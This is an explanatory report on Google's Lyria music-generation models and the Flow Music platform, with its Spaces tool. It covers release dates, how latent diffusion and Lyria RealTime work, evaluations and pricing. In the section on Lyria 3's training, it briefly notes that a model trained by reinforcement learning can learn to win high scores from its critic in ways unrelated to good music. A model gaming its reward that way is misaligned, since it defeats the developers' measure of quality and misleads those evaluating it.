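# Google's Lyria 3.5 music model and Flow Music Spaces

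## What Google released in July 2026

Lyria 3.5 is a Google AI model that turns a written description into a song, with or without singing. Spaces is a tool that uses AI to build an instrument, an effect or a small music app from a description in ordinary language. Google offers both through Google Flow Music, its music creation platform for web browsers and the iPhone. The company made an announcement about each in late July 2026, five days apart.

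Google announced an upgrade of Spaces on its Flow Music X account on Friday 24 July. Users can now generate and edit songs, split recordings into separate layers, and make images, lyrics and videos without leaving the tool, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google’s Flow Music adds song generation, editing and stem splitting to Spaces*. On Wednesday 29 July, Google (2026) announced Lyria 3.5 on its blog and began rolling it out in Flow Music. Users can generate songs with the model there, and Google says they can control a song's speed and length more easily than before.

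The Spaces upgrade and Lyria 3.5 did not depend on each other. When Google upgraded Spaces, Flow Music still ran on an older model, Lyria 3 Pro. Google left Spaces out of both its blog post of 29 July and *The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026), a recap that presents Lyria 3.5 as the model behind Flow Music. *Watch out, Suno*, an article on Lyria 3.5 in the trade publication Music Business Worldwide, mentions the Spaces upgrade only as the previous week's news.

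### The model, the platform and the tool

The names are easy to mix up because they all appear on the Flow Music site. Lyria is the music generation model, which produces audio from a prompt (the text or image a user supplies as an instruction). Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, announced the first Lyria in November 2023 and has released several versions since.

Lyria 3.5 accepts text and up to ten images, according to Google's developer guide, *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*. It returns a stereo recording at 44.1 kHz, the sampling rate of a CD, along with the lyrics and a description of the song's structure. Google DeepMind's product page, *Lyria 3.5*, gives a maximum length of three minutes. The same page lists Flow Music as one of several places where people can use Lyria, including the Gemini app and the video editor Google Vids.

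Flow Music is the platform, a site and app where users keep, edit and publish their songs and pay for credits. Google has changed the model it uses, from a preview of Lyria 3 in February 2026 to Lyria 3 Pro by May and Lyria 3.5 in July. Seth Forsgren started the platform with his bandmates and now manages it at Google. In May, he named the platform and the model separately when he offered musicians "Google Flow Music and Lyria 3 Pro" in *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists* (Forsgren, 2026).

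Flow Music also uses models other than Lyria. Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, handles the chat, Veo makes the videos, and Nano Banana makes the images. Users mostly deal with these models through Producer, the platform's chat assistant. Google describes Producer in its App Store listing as a "Gemini-powered agent", meaning a language model that can use other software to carry out a request. For example, musicians can ask Producer to make a video for a song, according to a guide to the platform by TuneCore, a company that distributes music for independent artists.

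Spaces, a tool inside the platform, lets users make software by describing it in ordinary language while an AI writes the code. Google calls this "vibe coding." In *ProducerAI* (Roman, 2026), Elias Roman, a senior director at Google Labs, the company's home for experimental products, says the results range from a simple keyboard to a modular patching environment, in which the user wires together blocks that make or alter sound. The App Store listing also includes music games. Google also calls each result a "Space."

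Lyria produces a recording, which sounds the same each time it plays, while a Space is something to play or to run other sounds through. Since 24 July, users can also make recordings inside Spaces, which is probably why the two layers have become harder to tell apart.

Press coverage has blurred what Google released. *Google Flow Music Spaces is becoming an all-in-one AI music studio* (Mirchandani, 2026), published by Digital Trends, describes Spaces in its summary as "collaborative workspaces". Users can share their mini-apps and remix other people's, but a reader might picture a shared project folder and miss that users can build instruments. *谷歌AI音乐再升级！Lyria 3.5更会写歌* (李), published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, contains a more consequential mix-up. It lists among Lyria 3.5's upgrades the ability to keep revising a song in conversation without regenerating all of it.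 Flow Music adds that ability; Google's developer guide says that generation with the model itself is a "single-turn process" and that refining a result through several prompts "is not supported".

Google's developer guide describes Lyria 3.5 as a "family" of models that includes the older Lyria 3 Clip, which makes only 30-second clips. In this report, "Lyria 3.5" means only the model that Google released on 29 July.

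### How a request becomes a song

One request described in Gizmodo's *Help! I Generated a Song With Google’s New Music Model* illustrates the division of labor. After the new model arrived, a Gizmodo writer signed up for Flow Music. Producer greeted the writer, suggested starting with a beat or an instrumental, and asked what the writer had been listening to. The writer replied with a long description of a style of experimental rock, expecting a drum track at most. Flow Music returned a complete song with lyrics and a title, "The Cartographer's Lung", followed by options for refining it.

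The reply went to Producer, which treated it as a request for music, and a prompt then went to Lyria, which generated the song. The writer concluded that the whole reply had served as the prompt. The song is consistent with that, but users cannot see whether Producer reworded the text first.

A prompt can be as loose as the Gizmodo writer's or much more detailed. Google advises developers to name a genre, instruments, a key, a mood and a tempo. Tempo is the speed of the music, measured in beats per minute (BPM), so 120 BPM is two beats a second. Google's sample prompts include a slow hip-hop beat at 85 BPM, a pop song at 120 and a dark trap beat at 140. Tempo affects the mood, and it also determines how many bars fit in a song of a given length. A two-minute song at 120 BPM has 240 beats, or 60 bars if each bar has four beats, and the song's sections have to fit into those bars.

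A prompt can also specify those sections. In most pop songs, the verses tell the story, with new words to the same melody each time. The chorus repeats both words and melody and is usually the part people remember. A bridge is a contrasting passage, typically heard once, before the last chorus. Users can write their own lyrics and label the parts with tags such as [Verse] and [Chorus], or they can provide a timetable. One of Google's examples plans a song of exactly one minute: ten seconds of soft beat and vinyl crackle, a verse about a rainy morning, a full-band chorus starting at 30 seconds, and a piano fade-out over the last ten seconds. According to the developer guide, the model works out the structure before it generates the audio.

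Lyria then returns the recording and the lyrics, and the user makes any further changes through the platform. Google's App Store listing suggests asking Producer to "make the bass punchier" or to have the lyrics sung in a deeper voice. Flow Music also has more exact controls. In April, Google added tools to replace or extend chosen parts of a track, which it suggested using, for example, to try five variations of a guitar solo, according to 9to5Google's *Google renames brand-new ProducerAI music editor to ‘Google Flow Music’*. In May, it let users highlight and change any part of a track, rewrite or translate the lyrics, and turn a song into a cover in another style, according to Android Central's *Google I/O gets into a Flow*.

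These controls matter because, as Google warns developers, the model can produce different results from the same prompt. Someone who likes a song except for its second chorus can't count on fixing it by changing one line of the prompt and sending it again, since the verses may change too. Replacing a single section avoids this problem, and that function is part of the platform rather than the model.

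### Taking the song apart, and taking it elsewhere

After the July upgrade, the user can keep working on the song inside Spaces, for instance by splitting it into stems, the separate layers of a recording, such as the vocals or the drums. Musicians who record in a studio usually have these layers from the start, but a generated song arrives as a single mixed file, so software has to separate them afterwards. The number of stems varies by product. The separator in Pro Tools, a recording and mixing program, produces up to six: vocals, drums, bass, guitar, keys and everything else, according to Avid's *Pro Tools Extensions*. With separate stems, a user could mute the singer or run only the drums through an echo effect built in Spaces.

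Producers record, arrange and mix music in a digital audio workstation, or DAW, such as Pro Tools, Ableton or Logic. Most professional producers already have a DAW and a way of working in it, and they add instruments and effects as plugins, small programs that run inside the DAW. VST3 and AU are two standard plugin formats. Magenta, a Google team that builds experimental music tools, made a plugin around one of its models because musicians were curious about such models but wanted them inside the programs they "know and trust".

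Google announced in the autumn that producers could export a Space as a VST3 or AU plugin and run it in their DAW, as Synthtopia's *Google Wants You To Vibe Code Audio Plugins* (2026) reported on 7 October. In July, then, Spaces were still mainly for use within Flow Music.

### Spaces before the upgrade

Spaces had been public for at least five months when it made headlines in the same week as a new model. Google wrote on X that the tool "just got a massive upgrade" and never claimed it was new. Roman described Spaces on 24 February, when the platform, then called ProducerAI, joined Google Labs. His description already included the custom instruments and effects, and the ability to share and remix other users' creations.

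Some reviewers noticed Spaces straight away. MusicRadar's *Google's ProducerAI can create customized instruments and effects in your browser* called it the most interesting thing about the platform, ahead of song generation. In April, the AI newsletter The Neuron published a demonstration of Flow Music with a Google employee. One segment covered Spaces, and its examples included a mini keyboard.

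On 24 July, Google expanded what users could do without leaving Spaces. Flow Music could already generate a song, extend it, replace a section or make a cover, but those functions were elsewhere on the platform. Google brought them into Spaces, along with stem splitting, images, lyrics and video. Mirchandani's headline, which describes Spaces as "becoming" a studio, is therefore more accurate than calling the update a launch.

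### Main dates

- 2022: Riffusion, the open-source project from which Flow Music descends, goes viral.
- November 2023: Google DeepMind announces the first Lyria model.
- 18 February 2026: Yawili and Hamed Torres (2026), in *A new way to express yourself*, announce Lyria 3 in the Gemini app.
- 24 February 2026: ProducerAI, the successor to Riffusion, joins Google Labs.
- April 2026: Google renames ProducerAI Google Flow Music.
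- 24 July 2026: Google adds song generation, editing and stem splitting to Spaces.
- 29 July 2026: Google releases Lyria 3.5 in Flow Music.
- 4 September 2026: Google (2026) brings Lyria 3.5 to the Gemini app and to developers.
- October 2026: Google lets users export Spaces as plugins.
- 19 November 2026: Doyle (2026), in *See some of the work from Google Flow and Flow Music Sessions*, presents custom audio tools from Google's artist residencies.

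## The Lyria models from 2023 to March 2026

By July 2026, Google had used the Lyria name for more than two and a half years. Most Lyria models take a prompt and return a finished recording, but Lyria RealTime plays music continuously while the user adjusts it.

| Model | Announced | Output | Where people could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyria | 16 November 2023 | Soundtracks of up to 30 seconds, with singing | Dream Track on YouTube, for a few US creators |
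| Lyria 2 | 24 April 2025 | Clips of about 30 seconds | Music AI Sandbox, later Google Cloud |
| Lyria RealTime | 24 April 2025 | A continuous stream | MusicFX DJ, and apps by outside developers |
| Lyria 3 | 18 February 2026 | 30-second songs with lyrics | Gemini app, Dream Track |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 25 March 2026 | Songs of up to three minutes, in sections | Gemini app, Google Vids, ProducerAI, developer services |

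### Dream Track and the first Lyria

The first Lyria could generate instruments and singing together, continue a piece of music, and turn one kind of sound into another, according to Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023). The company said music is harder to generate than speech because several voices and instruments often sound at once, and because a long passage has to stay coherent from one phrase or verse to the next.

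The model's main outlet was Dream Track, an experiment in Shorts, YouTube's short-video format. YouTube limited the experiment to a small group of creators in the United States. A user typed a topic and picked one of nine artists, among them Charlie Puth, Charli XCX, John Legend and T-Pain. Lyria then generated a soundtrack of up to 30 seconds with lyrics, a backing track and an imitation of that artist's voice. All nine artists had agreed to take part.

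Google DeepMind also showed tools it was designing with professional musicians. The tools could turn a sung melody into a horn line, or chords played on a keyboard into a choir. They became the Music AI Sandbox, which Google shared with musicians through a YouTube program.

Dream Track changed direction within a year. In October 2024, Google DeepMind announced in *New generative AI tools open the doors of music creation* that US creators could use it to generate instrumental soundtracks from a text prompt. When Google added Lyria 3 to Dream Track in 2026, the model generated vocals in original voices rather than copying the artists', according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google just launched Lyria 3*.

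### Lyria 2 and Lyria RealTime

Google DeepMind introduced Lyria 2 on 24 April 2025 with a new version of the Music AI Sandbox, and invited more US musicians, producers and songwriters to sign up. Google DeepMind's *Music AI Sandbox, now with new features and broader access* (2025) describes three tools. Create makes clips from a description, and musicians can place their own lyrics on a timeline and set the tempo and key. Extend continues a clip, which can be the musician's own recording. Edit changes the style of all or part of a clip, and can fill gaps and build transitions. Clips in the Sandbox ran to roughly 30 seconds, according to The Batch's *Music Generation for Pros*. Flow Music later offered similar functions to everyone.

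Developers got a narrower version than musicians in the Sandbox, who could supply lyrics. The developer version produces only instrumentals, accepts prompts only in US English, and costs $0.06 per 30 seconds of music. Google Cloud's *Lyria 2* lists a maximum of 32.8 seconds per clip and four clips per prompt, and gives the general release date as 27 October 2025.

Google DeepMind announced Lyria RealTime on the same day, although the public had already used a form of it in MusicFX DJ, the first public experiment with the model according to Google DeepMind's *Lyria RealTime API*. MusicFX DJ, which Google relaunched in October 2024, is a website where users enter several prompts, such as a genre and an instrument, and use sliders to set how strongly each one shapes the music. In 2025, Google let developers build on the model and made a plugin, The Infinite Crate, that feeds the model's output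 into a digital audio workstation. The musician Toro y Moi also improvised with the model on stage before the keynote of Google's developer conference that year.

### Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro

With Lyria 3, Google moved song generation from trials with musicians to the general public. From 18 February 2026, any adult with the Gemini app could describe a song, or upload a photo or video, and get a 30-second track with cover art. The Batch's *Gemini's Music Generator* reports that the app had more than 750 million users.

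Yawili and Hamed Torres claimed three improvements over earlier Lyria models: the model writes the lyrics itself, users have more control over style, vocals and tempo, and the tracks are more realistic and musically complex. The model launched in eight languages, including Hindi, Japanese and Korean. They wrote that the aim was to give people a fun way to express themselves, not "to create a musical masterpiece".

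When a user gives the app a photo or video, Gemini converts it into text and passes the text to Lyria 3, according to The Batch. A song made from photos of a dog on a hike therefore depends on how well Gemini describes them.

Google announced Lyria 3 Pro five weeks later. It makes tracks of up to three minutes, and users can ask for intros, verses, choruses and bridges, according to Google's *Create longer musical tracks in the Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro* (2026). The longer tracks leave room for these sections. At 120 BPM, 30 seconds is 15 bars, which is enough for a verse and perhaps a short chorus, while three minutes is 90 bars, which is enough to repeat both.

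Google made Lyria 3 Pro available in more places than any earlier Lyria model. In the Gemini app, Google offered the longer tracks to paying subscribers first. It also added the model to Google Vids and to ProducerAI (later Flow Music), where free users had access too. Businesses could use it through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models, and other developers through the Gemini API.

Developers could choose between Lyria 3 Pro and Lyria 3 Clip, which generates 30-second clips. Google Cloud's *Lyria 3* dates both models to 25 March 2026. Both accept text and images and produce stereo sound at 44.1 kHz, according to *Genera música con Lyria 3*, the Spanish edition of Google's developer guide. Lyria 2 had used 48 kHz, but the lower rate still covers every frequency that people can hear.

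### How latent diffusion makes a song

Google's researchers did not explain how Lyria and Lyria 2 generate sound when they announced the models. Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), the model card for Lyria 3, has one sentence on the subject: the model "utilizes latent diffusion, applied to temporal audio latents". A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model, its data and its limits. A latent is a compressed description of something, here a recording, and "temporal" presumably means that the latents follow the order of the music.

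*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) explains the method in detail, and developers have published open models that use it or a close variant.

**Compression.** Digital audio is a long list of numbers. At 44.1 kHz, each channel has 44,100 numbers per second, so three minutes of stereo contains 180 × 44,100 × 2 = 15,876,000. A verse may last 20 seconds or more, so a model that worked on the raw list would have to connect numbers millions of steps apart to make the second chorus match the first.

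Latent diffusion models avoid this by working on a much shorter sequence. One network, the encoder, compresses the recording, and another, the decoder, turns the compressed version back into sound. Developers train the two together on real recordings until the decoder's output closely matches the original.

Google has published no compression rate for Lyria 3, but two other models give an idea of the scale. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) describes an encoder that takes 44.1 kHz stereo, the format Lyria 3 produces, and shortens it by a factor of 4,096 into frames of 256 numbers each. Three minutes of music becomes about 1,938 frames, or roughly 496,000 numbers, which is 1/32 of the original amount. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model that uses 25 frames per second with 64 numbers in each, so three minutes takes 4,500 frames but only 288,000 numbers.

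The number of frames has the largest effect on the amount of computation. Stable Audio 3 generates its frames with a transformer, a type of network that relates each position in a sequence to every other. This makes about 3.8 million pairs of positions for 1,938 frames, compared with about 63 trillion for the 7.9 million time points of the raw recording.

**Training.** The main network learns by removing noise from real music. The developer takes the compressed frames of a recording and mixes random noise into them:

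noisy value = *a* × clean value + *b* × noise

The values of *a* and *b* determine how much of the music remains. The network receives the noisy frames, the noise level and a text description of the recording, and predicts the noise. For example, if one number in a frame has a clean value of 0.8 and noise of −0.5, with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.8, the noisy value is 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08. If the network correctly predicts −0.5, the clean value can be recovered, since (0.08 + 0.40) / 0.6 = 0.8. If it predicts −0.3, its squared error is 0.04, and training adjusts the network to reduce such errors.

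Training repeats this at every noise level. When the noise is light, the network only has to clean up details. When the input is almost all noise, the network can do well only by relying on the description and on what music of that kind usually sounds like, and this ability makes generation possible.

To make a new song, the system starts with frames of pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the system removes some of it, and the network predicts again from the slightly cleaner result. Every pass covers the whole song, so the system does not generate the music in the order it plays.

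The number of passes largely determines the speed. Gong and colleagues trained a faster version of their model that needs 8 passes instead of 50 and makes a four-minute track in about a second on a data-center chip. The Medium version of Stable Audio 3 also uses 8, according to *Adapting a Latent Audio Diffusion Model to Historical Guqin Recordings* (2026). Google has not given a figure for Lyria 3.

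**Guidance.** The text description steers each pass. In the usual method, the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without it, and the system exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + *w* × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

If the model predicts 0.2 for some number without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a weight *w* of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. Higher weights make the music follow the prompt more closely, but they also make the results more alike, as Modrzejewski and colleagues note. A developer can therefore increase prompt adherence somewhat by giving up variety, without improving the model.

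**Decoding.** When the last pass is over, the decoder turns the frames into an ordinary recording.

Each song in Flow Music begins as random noise, so the same prompt can produce a different song each time. The process can also regenerate one part of a song and keep the rest. Stable Audio 3 does this with a mask that marks the frames to keep, and the network fills in the others to fit. Google has not said how Flow Music replaces a section, but a mask would be an obvious way to do it.

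Lyria 3 also returns lyrics as text. Latent diffusion removes noise from audio frames and does not write words, so some other component probably does, though Google DeepMind mentions none in the model card. In ACE-Step 1.5, a language model first turns the user's request into a plan with a tempo, key, length, structure and lyrics, and a diffusion model then produces the sound. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that such combinations have become common in song generation. Google says its newer Lyria models work out a structure before generating audio, which would fit this design but does not confirm it.

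### How Lyria RealTime keeps playing

Lyria RealTime generates music in order, two seconds at a time, so it can respond to a player partway through a piece. A model that refines a whole song at once cannot, because it forms the ending along with the beginning. The Lyria Team's *Live Music Models* (2025) explains the mechanism, but mostly describes Magenta RealTime, a smaller, downloadable model with the same general architecture.

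Both models treat music somewhat as a language model treats text. An encoder turns each second of sound into 25 frames and describes each frame with a series of tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of 1,024. The first token gives a rough version of the sound, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error. Magenta RealTime generates 16 tokens per frame, or 400 per second of music. Lyria RealTime uses a small extra network to add 48 finer tokens per frame, which slightly improves the sound.

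The model generates the next two seconds of audio from two inputs. One is a rough version of the last ten seconds of its own output, with only four tokens per frame. The other is a list of numbers that represents the style the player has asked for. If the player mixes "techno" and "flute", the system takes a weighted average of the numbers for each, and moving a slider changes the weights. A decoder then turns the new tokens into sound, and the cycle repeats. The computer has to finish each chunk before the previous one stops playing, or there will be a gap. The larger version of Magenta RealTime runs at 1.8 times playback speed on a data-center chip.

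The Lyria Team trained the model on style numbers that it had computed from recordings, but users describe styles in words. The system represents both words and recordings as numbers in a shared space, but the two sets of numbers remain easy to tell apart, and the sound got worse when the team used words. For Lyria RealTime, the team trained another small network to convert the numbers for a text prompt into ones that resemble those of a high-quality recording.

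Lyria RealTime also has direct controls for tempo, key, brightness and density (how many notes start in a given time), and players can turn off groups of instruments. The researchers had no recordings with tempo labels, so they ran beat-detection software over their training data, and they used stem separation to measure the instruments. The model first predicts values for these features and then generates music to match. A player's setting strongly shifts the odds of those predictions but doesn't always determine them.

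Google DeepMind's developer page is optimistic in listing a maximum delay of two seconds between a change and its effect. According to *Live Music Models*, a new style prompt may take "two or more seconds" to influence the music. *DEMON* (2026), a paper on a competing real-time system, also treats two seconds as the minimum, since changes take effect only when a new chunk begins. A drummer or pianist could not play in time with that delay, but it may not bother someone slowly blending styles as a DJ would.

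The ten-second memory is a more serious limit for anyone who wants a song. At 120 BPM, ten seconds is five bars. The model can keep a groove or a chord progression going, but it has no access to a chorus it played a minute ago, so it cannot deliberately repeat it. The Lyria Team acknowledges that the models do not create longer song structures automatically.

Five music enthusiasts encountered this when they tried MusicFX DJ in half-hour sessions run by the developer. One compared using it to improvising with other musicians. Another liked the constant small variations, but a melody he enjoyed would sometimes disappear, and he had no way to get it back. One or two prompts worked well, but prompts became less predictable as participants added more. A few short sessions run by the developer are weak evidence, but the complaints are what one would expect from the design.

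Modrzejewski and colleagues found only one comparison of token-based generation and diffusion-type methods that used the same data and architecture, and no method performed best overall. Google continued to offer both approaches, and developers could use Lyria 3 Pro and Lyria RealTime side by side.

### What Google disclosed about training Lyria 3

The model card for Lyria 3 is short and, according to Google DeepMind, also covers later versions. The company updated it in March 2026, the month it released Lyria 3 Pro. Google DeepMind trained the model on audio with text captions "at different levels of detail", but does not give the sources, number or total length of the recordings.

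The network learns the link between words and sound from the captions. If a caption mentions only "jazz", the model can learn the genre but not what a brushed snare drum sounds like. A more detailed caption can teach it that, and training on both kinds prepares the model for short and long prompts. Google DeepMind does not say who or what wrote the captions. Developers often use AI to write them because good descriptions of music are scarce. Gong and colleagues, for instance, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro describe five million audio samples, then trained their own models on those descriptions to caption the remaining millions.

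Google DeepMind removed duplicates, unsafe material and low-quality recordings from the training data. Removing duplicates makes a model less likely to memorize and reproduce a recording. The company trained Lyria 3 on its own TPU chips with its software tools JAX and ML Pathways.

The card mentions the training stages only in a list of safety measures, between the filtering of data and the watermark. There are three:

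- **Conditional pre-training.** Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from the bulk of its data. "Conditional" usually means that the developer labels the examples with some property, so that the label can steer the model later. Some music developers label recording quality, for example, and then ask for high quality when they generate.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The developer continues training on a smaller set of carefully chosen examples.
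- **Reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback.** The model generates music, people or a "critic" score it, and training makes high-scoring results more likely. Google DeepMind doesn't define "critic", but the word normally means another AI model that does the scoring.

The Batch presents these as the three phases of Lyria 3's training, which is a reasonable reading. But Google DeepMind lists them as safety measures, so the card offers no direct evidence of how much they improved the music. In October 2024, the company credited "a novel reinforcement learning approach" with making its latest music models sound better and follow prompts more closely. It would be surprising if it had used the same kind of method on Lyria 3 only for safety.

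A known weakness of reinforcement learning is that a model can learn to get high scores from the critic that rates its output in ways that have little to do with good music. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the score as the model drifts from its earlier version. They also warn that an evaluation is circular if it uses the same critic as training. Google DeepMind names neither its critic nor its automated tests, so outsiders cannot check whether Lyria 3's evaluation was circular.

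### Did Lyria 3 improve on Lyria 2?

Google DeepMind developed its evaluation of Lyria 3 with music experts. The evaluation tested whether the model could represent concepts such as genres, moods and instruments across a wide range of prompts, some similar to the training data and some not. People and automated tests rated the results on musical quality and aesthetics, vocal quality, audio fidelity (how clean and clear the sound is) and how well they followed the prompt. The company compared Lyria 3 with several models, including Lyria 2.

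Human ratings seem to have mattered. In *Inside Lyria 3, Google's music generation model*, an episode of the company podcast Google AI: Release Notes, three members of the Google DeepMind team discussed the importance of "vibe" in these evaluations and judging music through taste and expertise.

The design is sensible, but the results take up two sentences and contain no numbers. Google DeepMind says Lyria 3 "improved significantly" on Lyria 2 in audio fidelity and, with lyrics, followed both simple and complex instructions more accurately. It doesn't say whether "significantly" refers to a statistical test or just means "a lot". It reports no results for musical or vocal quality, although it tested both, and it doesn't name any competitors or say how many prompts and raters it used.

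There is one independent comparison of Lyria 2 and Lyria 3, *TTM-Bench* (Adorni, Papandrea and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 music generators. The researchers extracted descriptions of 100 commercially released tracks and had a language model turn them into prompts. Each generator produced 2,000 clips of 30 seconds. Software then removed the vocals and scored how closely the rest matched the prompt and the original track.

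| Measure | Lyria 2 | Lyria 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Match between sound and prompt | 0.380 | 0.460 |
| Match in genre | 0.647 | 0.665 |
| Match in tempo and tone color | 0.827 | 0.868 |
| Combined score | 0.585 | 0.634 |
| Average time for 30 seconds of music | 36.4 s | 11.6 s |
| Price for 30 seconds of music | $0.10 | $0.04 |

Lyria 3 did better on every measure, and its score for tempo and tone color was the highest of all 13 systems. The choice of tracks is unlikely to explain the gain. The researchers estimated that choosing different tracks could shift the difference between Lyria 3 and Stable Audio 2.5, which tied for the best combined score, by about 0.013 either way. The gap between the two Lyria models is almost four times that. The times and prices are those of fal.ai, a company that hosts AI models for others, so they reflect its service as well as Google's models.

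However, Adorni and colleagues tailored the prompts to what each system accepts, so Lyria 2 and Lyria 3 did not necessarily receive the same instructions. They also have not yet checked their combined score against listeners' opinions. Their test hardly overlaps with Google DeepMind's two claims, because they did not measure audio fidelity and they left out the singing, while the claim about prompts concerns songs with lyrics.

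## How Riffusion became Google Flow Music

Flow Music began in December 2022 as Riffusion, a hobby project by Seth Forsgren and Hayk Martiros. They took Stable Diffusion, an open model that makes images from text, and trained it further on pictures of sound. They published the model, its code, and a web app where anyone could type a prompt and hear the result.

### Making music from pictures

The pictures are spectrograms, which show time from left to right and pitch from bottom to top, with color showing how loud each pitch is at each moment. A steady tone appears as a horizontal line, and a drum hit as a vertical one. In *Riffusion*, Forsgren and Martiros drew a spectrogram by hand and converted it to audio. Two curves became audible pitches, and four vertical lines sounded like a hi-hat cymbal.

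They kept Stable Diffusion's design and only trained it further on captioned spectrograms, as they explain in the model's documentation, *Riffusion v1 Model*. Stable Diffusion could already connect words with images, and its text encoder links words of similar meaning, so Riffusion could often handle words that were missing from the captions. Riffusion generated each spectrogram by latent diffusion, the method Google DeepMind later used for Lyria 3.

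Turning the picture back into sound was harder because the picture lacked the phase of each wave, meaning the point the wave has reached in its cycle. Phase affects the sound because two waves of the same pitch reinforce each other if they rise together and cancel out if one rises as the other falls. Forsgren and Martiros left phases out because phases are "chaotic and hard to learn", and estimated them afterwards with a standard method, the Griffin-Lim algorithm.

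The algorithm begins with arbitrary phases and converts the picture to sound. It computes a spectrogram of that sound, keeps the new phases, restores the loudness values from the original picture, and converts again. Neighboring columns of the picture describe overlapping stretches of sound, so only some combinations of phases fit together, and each round brings the phases closer to such a combination. A tutorial from OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running AI models, uses 32 rounds. The algorithm uses no information about how music normally sounds, and its output is an approximation. Newer models such as Stable Audio 3 don't need this step, because their decoders are trained to produce the recording itself.

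The picture also limited the range of frequencies. In OpenVINO's version, each image is 512 by 512 pixels and covers five seconds of sound at frequencies up to 10,000 Hz. Each column represents about a hundredth of a second. The rows follow a scale based on how people perceive pitch, so they are about 4 Hz apart in the bass and 50 Hz apart near the top. Young listeners can hear up to about 20,000 Hz, so the images leave out the highest octave they can hear, which gives cymbals much of their shimmer.

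The five-second clip length was the most serious limit for anyone who wanted a song. At 96 BPM, five seconds is two bars of four beats. Forsgren and Martiros couldn't simply play one clip after another, because clips made from the same prompt differed in key, tempo and the position of the first beat.

To solve this, they generated every clip from the same starting picture, which contained a whole number of bars. The system added noise to this picture, then removed the noise guided by the new prompt, so the rhythm mostly survived while the instruments changed. They also moved from one clip to the next in small steps, blending two prompts or two sets of starting noise and generating a new clip from each blend. One of their favorite examples, which lasts 1 minute 42 seconds, turns the sound of typing into jazz in 20 steps.

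The app could play indefinitely, but it couldn't structure a song into verses or bring back a chorus. The starting image also fixed the tempo, and Forsgren and Martiros warned that prompting for a much faster genre gave poor, generic results. TechCrunch's *Try ‘Riffusion,’ an AI model that composes music by visualizing it* (2022) called the sound strange and interesting, but not complex or high-fidelity. That seems fair for a hobby project built on an existing image model.

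### From ProducerAI to Google

The company launched ProducerAI, the successor to Riffusion, in July 2025, according to Roth's *Google Acquires ProducerAI AI Music Platform to Integrate with Lyria 3 Model*. By the time Google took it over, ProducerAI ran on a proprietary model, probably one of the FUZZ models. The Iranian technology site RGB.ir notes in *Google Flow Music, formerly Riffusion* that a leaderboard by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists the FUZZ models under the name Producer.ai.

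On 24 February 2026, Roman announced that ProducerAI was "joining" Google Labs. He gave no price and did not call the deal an acquisition, although Music Business Worldwide and other outlets did. According to Music In Africa's *Google acquires ProducerAI, brings team into Labs and DeepMind*, ProducerAI executive Kendall Rankin wrote on LinkedIn that the whole team was expected to move to Google, some to Google Labs and others to Google DeepMind.

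ProducerAI also switched from its own model to a preview of Google DeepMind's Lyria 3. Roman said the new model let users control the tempo and the timing of the lyrics.

Roman called ProducerAI a "creative collaborator" for artists of every level and said its community included the rapper Lecrae and the duo The Chainsmokers. He used it himself to make birthday songs for people he loves and workout soundtracks, and to experiment with mixing genres. He wrote that the joy of making music mattered as much as the results.

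In May, Forsgren suggested more professional uses, such as exploring a new direction for an album or putting the final touches on lyrics. TuneCore also mentions making high-quality demos. The platform can serve both hobbyists and professionals because prompts can be as loose or as detailed as the user likes.

Google dropped the ProducerAI name in April, two months after the deal. The new name, Google Flow Music, matched Flow, Google's suite of AI tools for images and video. In August, riffusion.com still opened the Flow Music site, according to RGB.ir.

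### What users could do by the end of May

Google announced updates to Flow and Flow Music together at its developer conference on 19 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Flow adds agentic brainstorming, more precise editing tools and sharing features* (2026). By then, users could ask Producer for a complete song and then ask for changes to it.

The requests could be technical, such as TuneCore's example of asking for a quarter-note delay on the main synthesizer part. This is an echo that arrives one beat after the original sound, or half a second later at 120 BPM. Users could also speak their commands, according to a walkthrough by Geeky Gadgets.

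Two of Flow Music's main editing tools resembled things that Riffusion could do in 2022. One let users make a cover of a whole song in another style, much as Forsgren and Martiros had turned a rock guitar solo into an acoustic fiddle solo by adding noise to the original and regenerating it with a new prompt. The other let users highlight a section of a song and replace it. Riffusion's code could similarly restrict generation to one part of a picture.

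Lyric editing was a bigger change, because Riffusion accepted only a description of the sound and users had no lyrics to edit. In Flow Music, users could rewrite or translate a song's lyrics, and Forsgren suggested trying out vocals in another language. For instance, a songwriter could hear a Spanish version before hiring a singer to record it.

Users could also make a music video with Veo and choose the video's characters and visual style. However, the song tools did not work from an existing video's timeline. Someone scoring a film had to write the times of the important moments into the prompt, according to Sonilo (2026), which sells a competing soundtrack tool.

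The iPhone app offered song generation, remixing, audio effects, videos and Spaces. Google says in the App Store listing that users can also publish songs, make playlists and follow other artists, and that the app gradually learns each user's taste. Users could remix songs that other creators had made public.

### Plans, downloads and ownership

Flow Music has a free plan and three paid ones. Google's general AI plans also include a Flow Music plan. RGB.ir recorded the prices below on 12 August 2026; they are per month with yearly billing. Google's undated help pages for its AI subscriptions give the same monthly credits.

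| Flow Music plan | Included with | Price | Credits | Google's estimate | Songs generated at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | – | $0 | Daily top-up | – | 2 |
| Starter | Google AI Plus | $6 | 3,000 a month | 600 songs | 8 |
| Plus | Google AI Pro | $18 | 10,000 a month | 2,000 songs | 12 |
| Member | Google AI Ultra | $48 | 30,000 a month | 6,000 songs | 16 |

The estimates work out to five credits per song, or about one cent on the Starter plan and 0.8 cents on the Member plan. These figures apply only if the user keeps every result. Someone who generates ten versions of each song and keeps one would finish 60 songs a month on Starter instead of 600.

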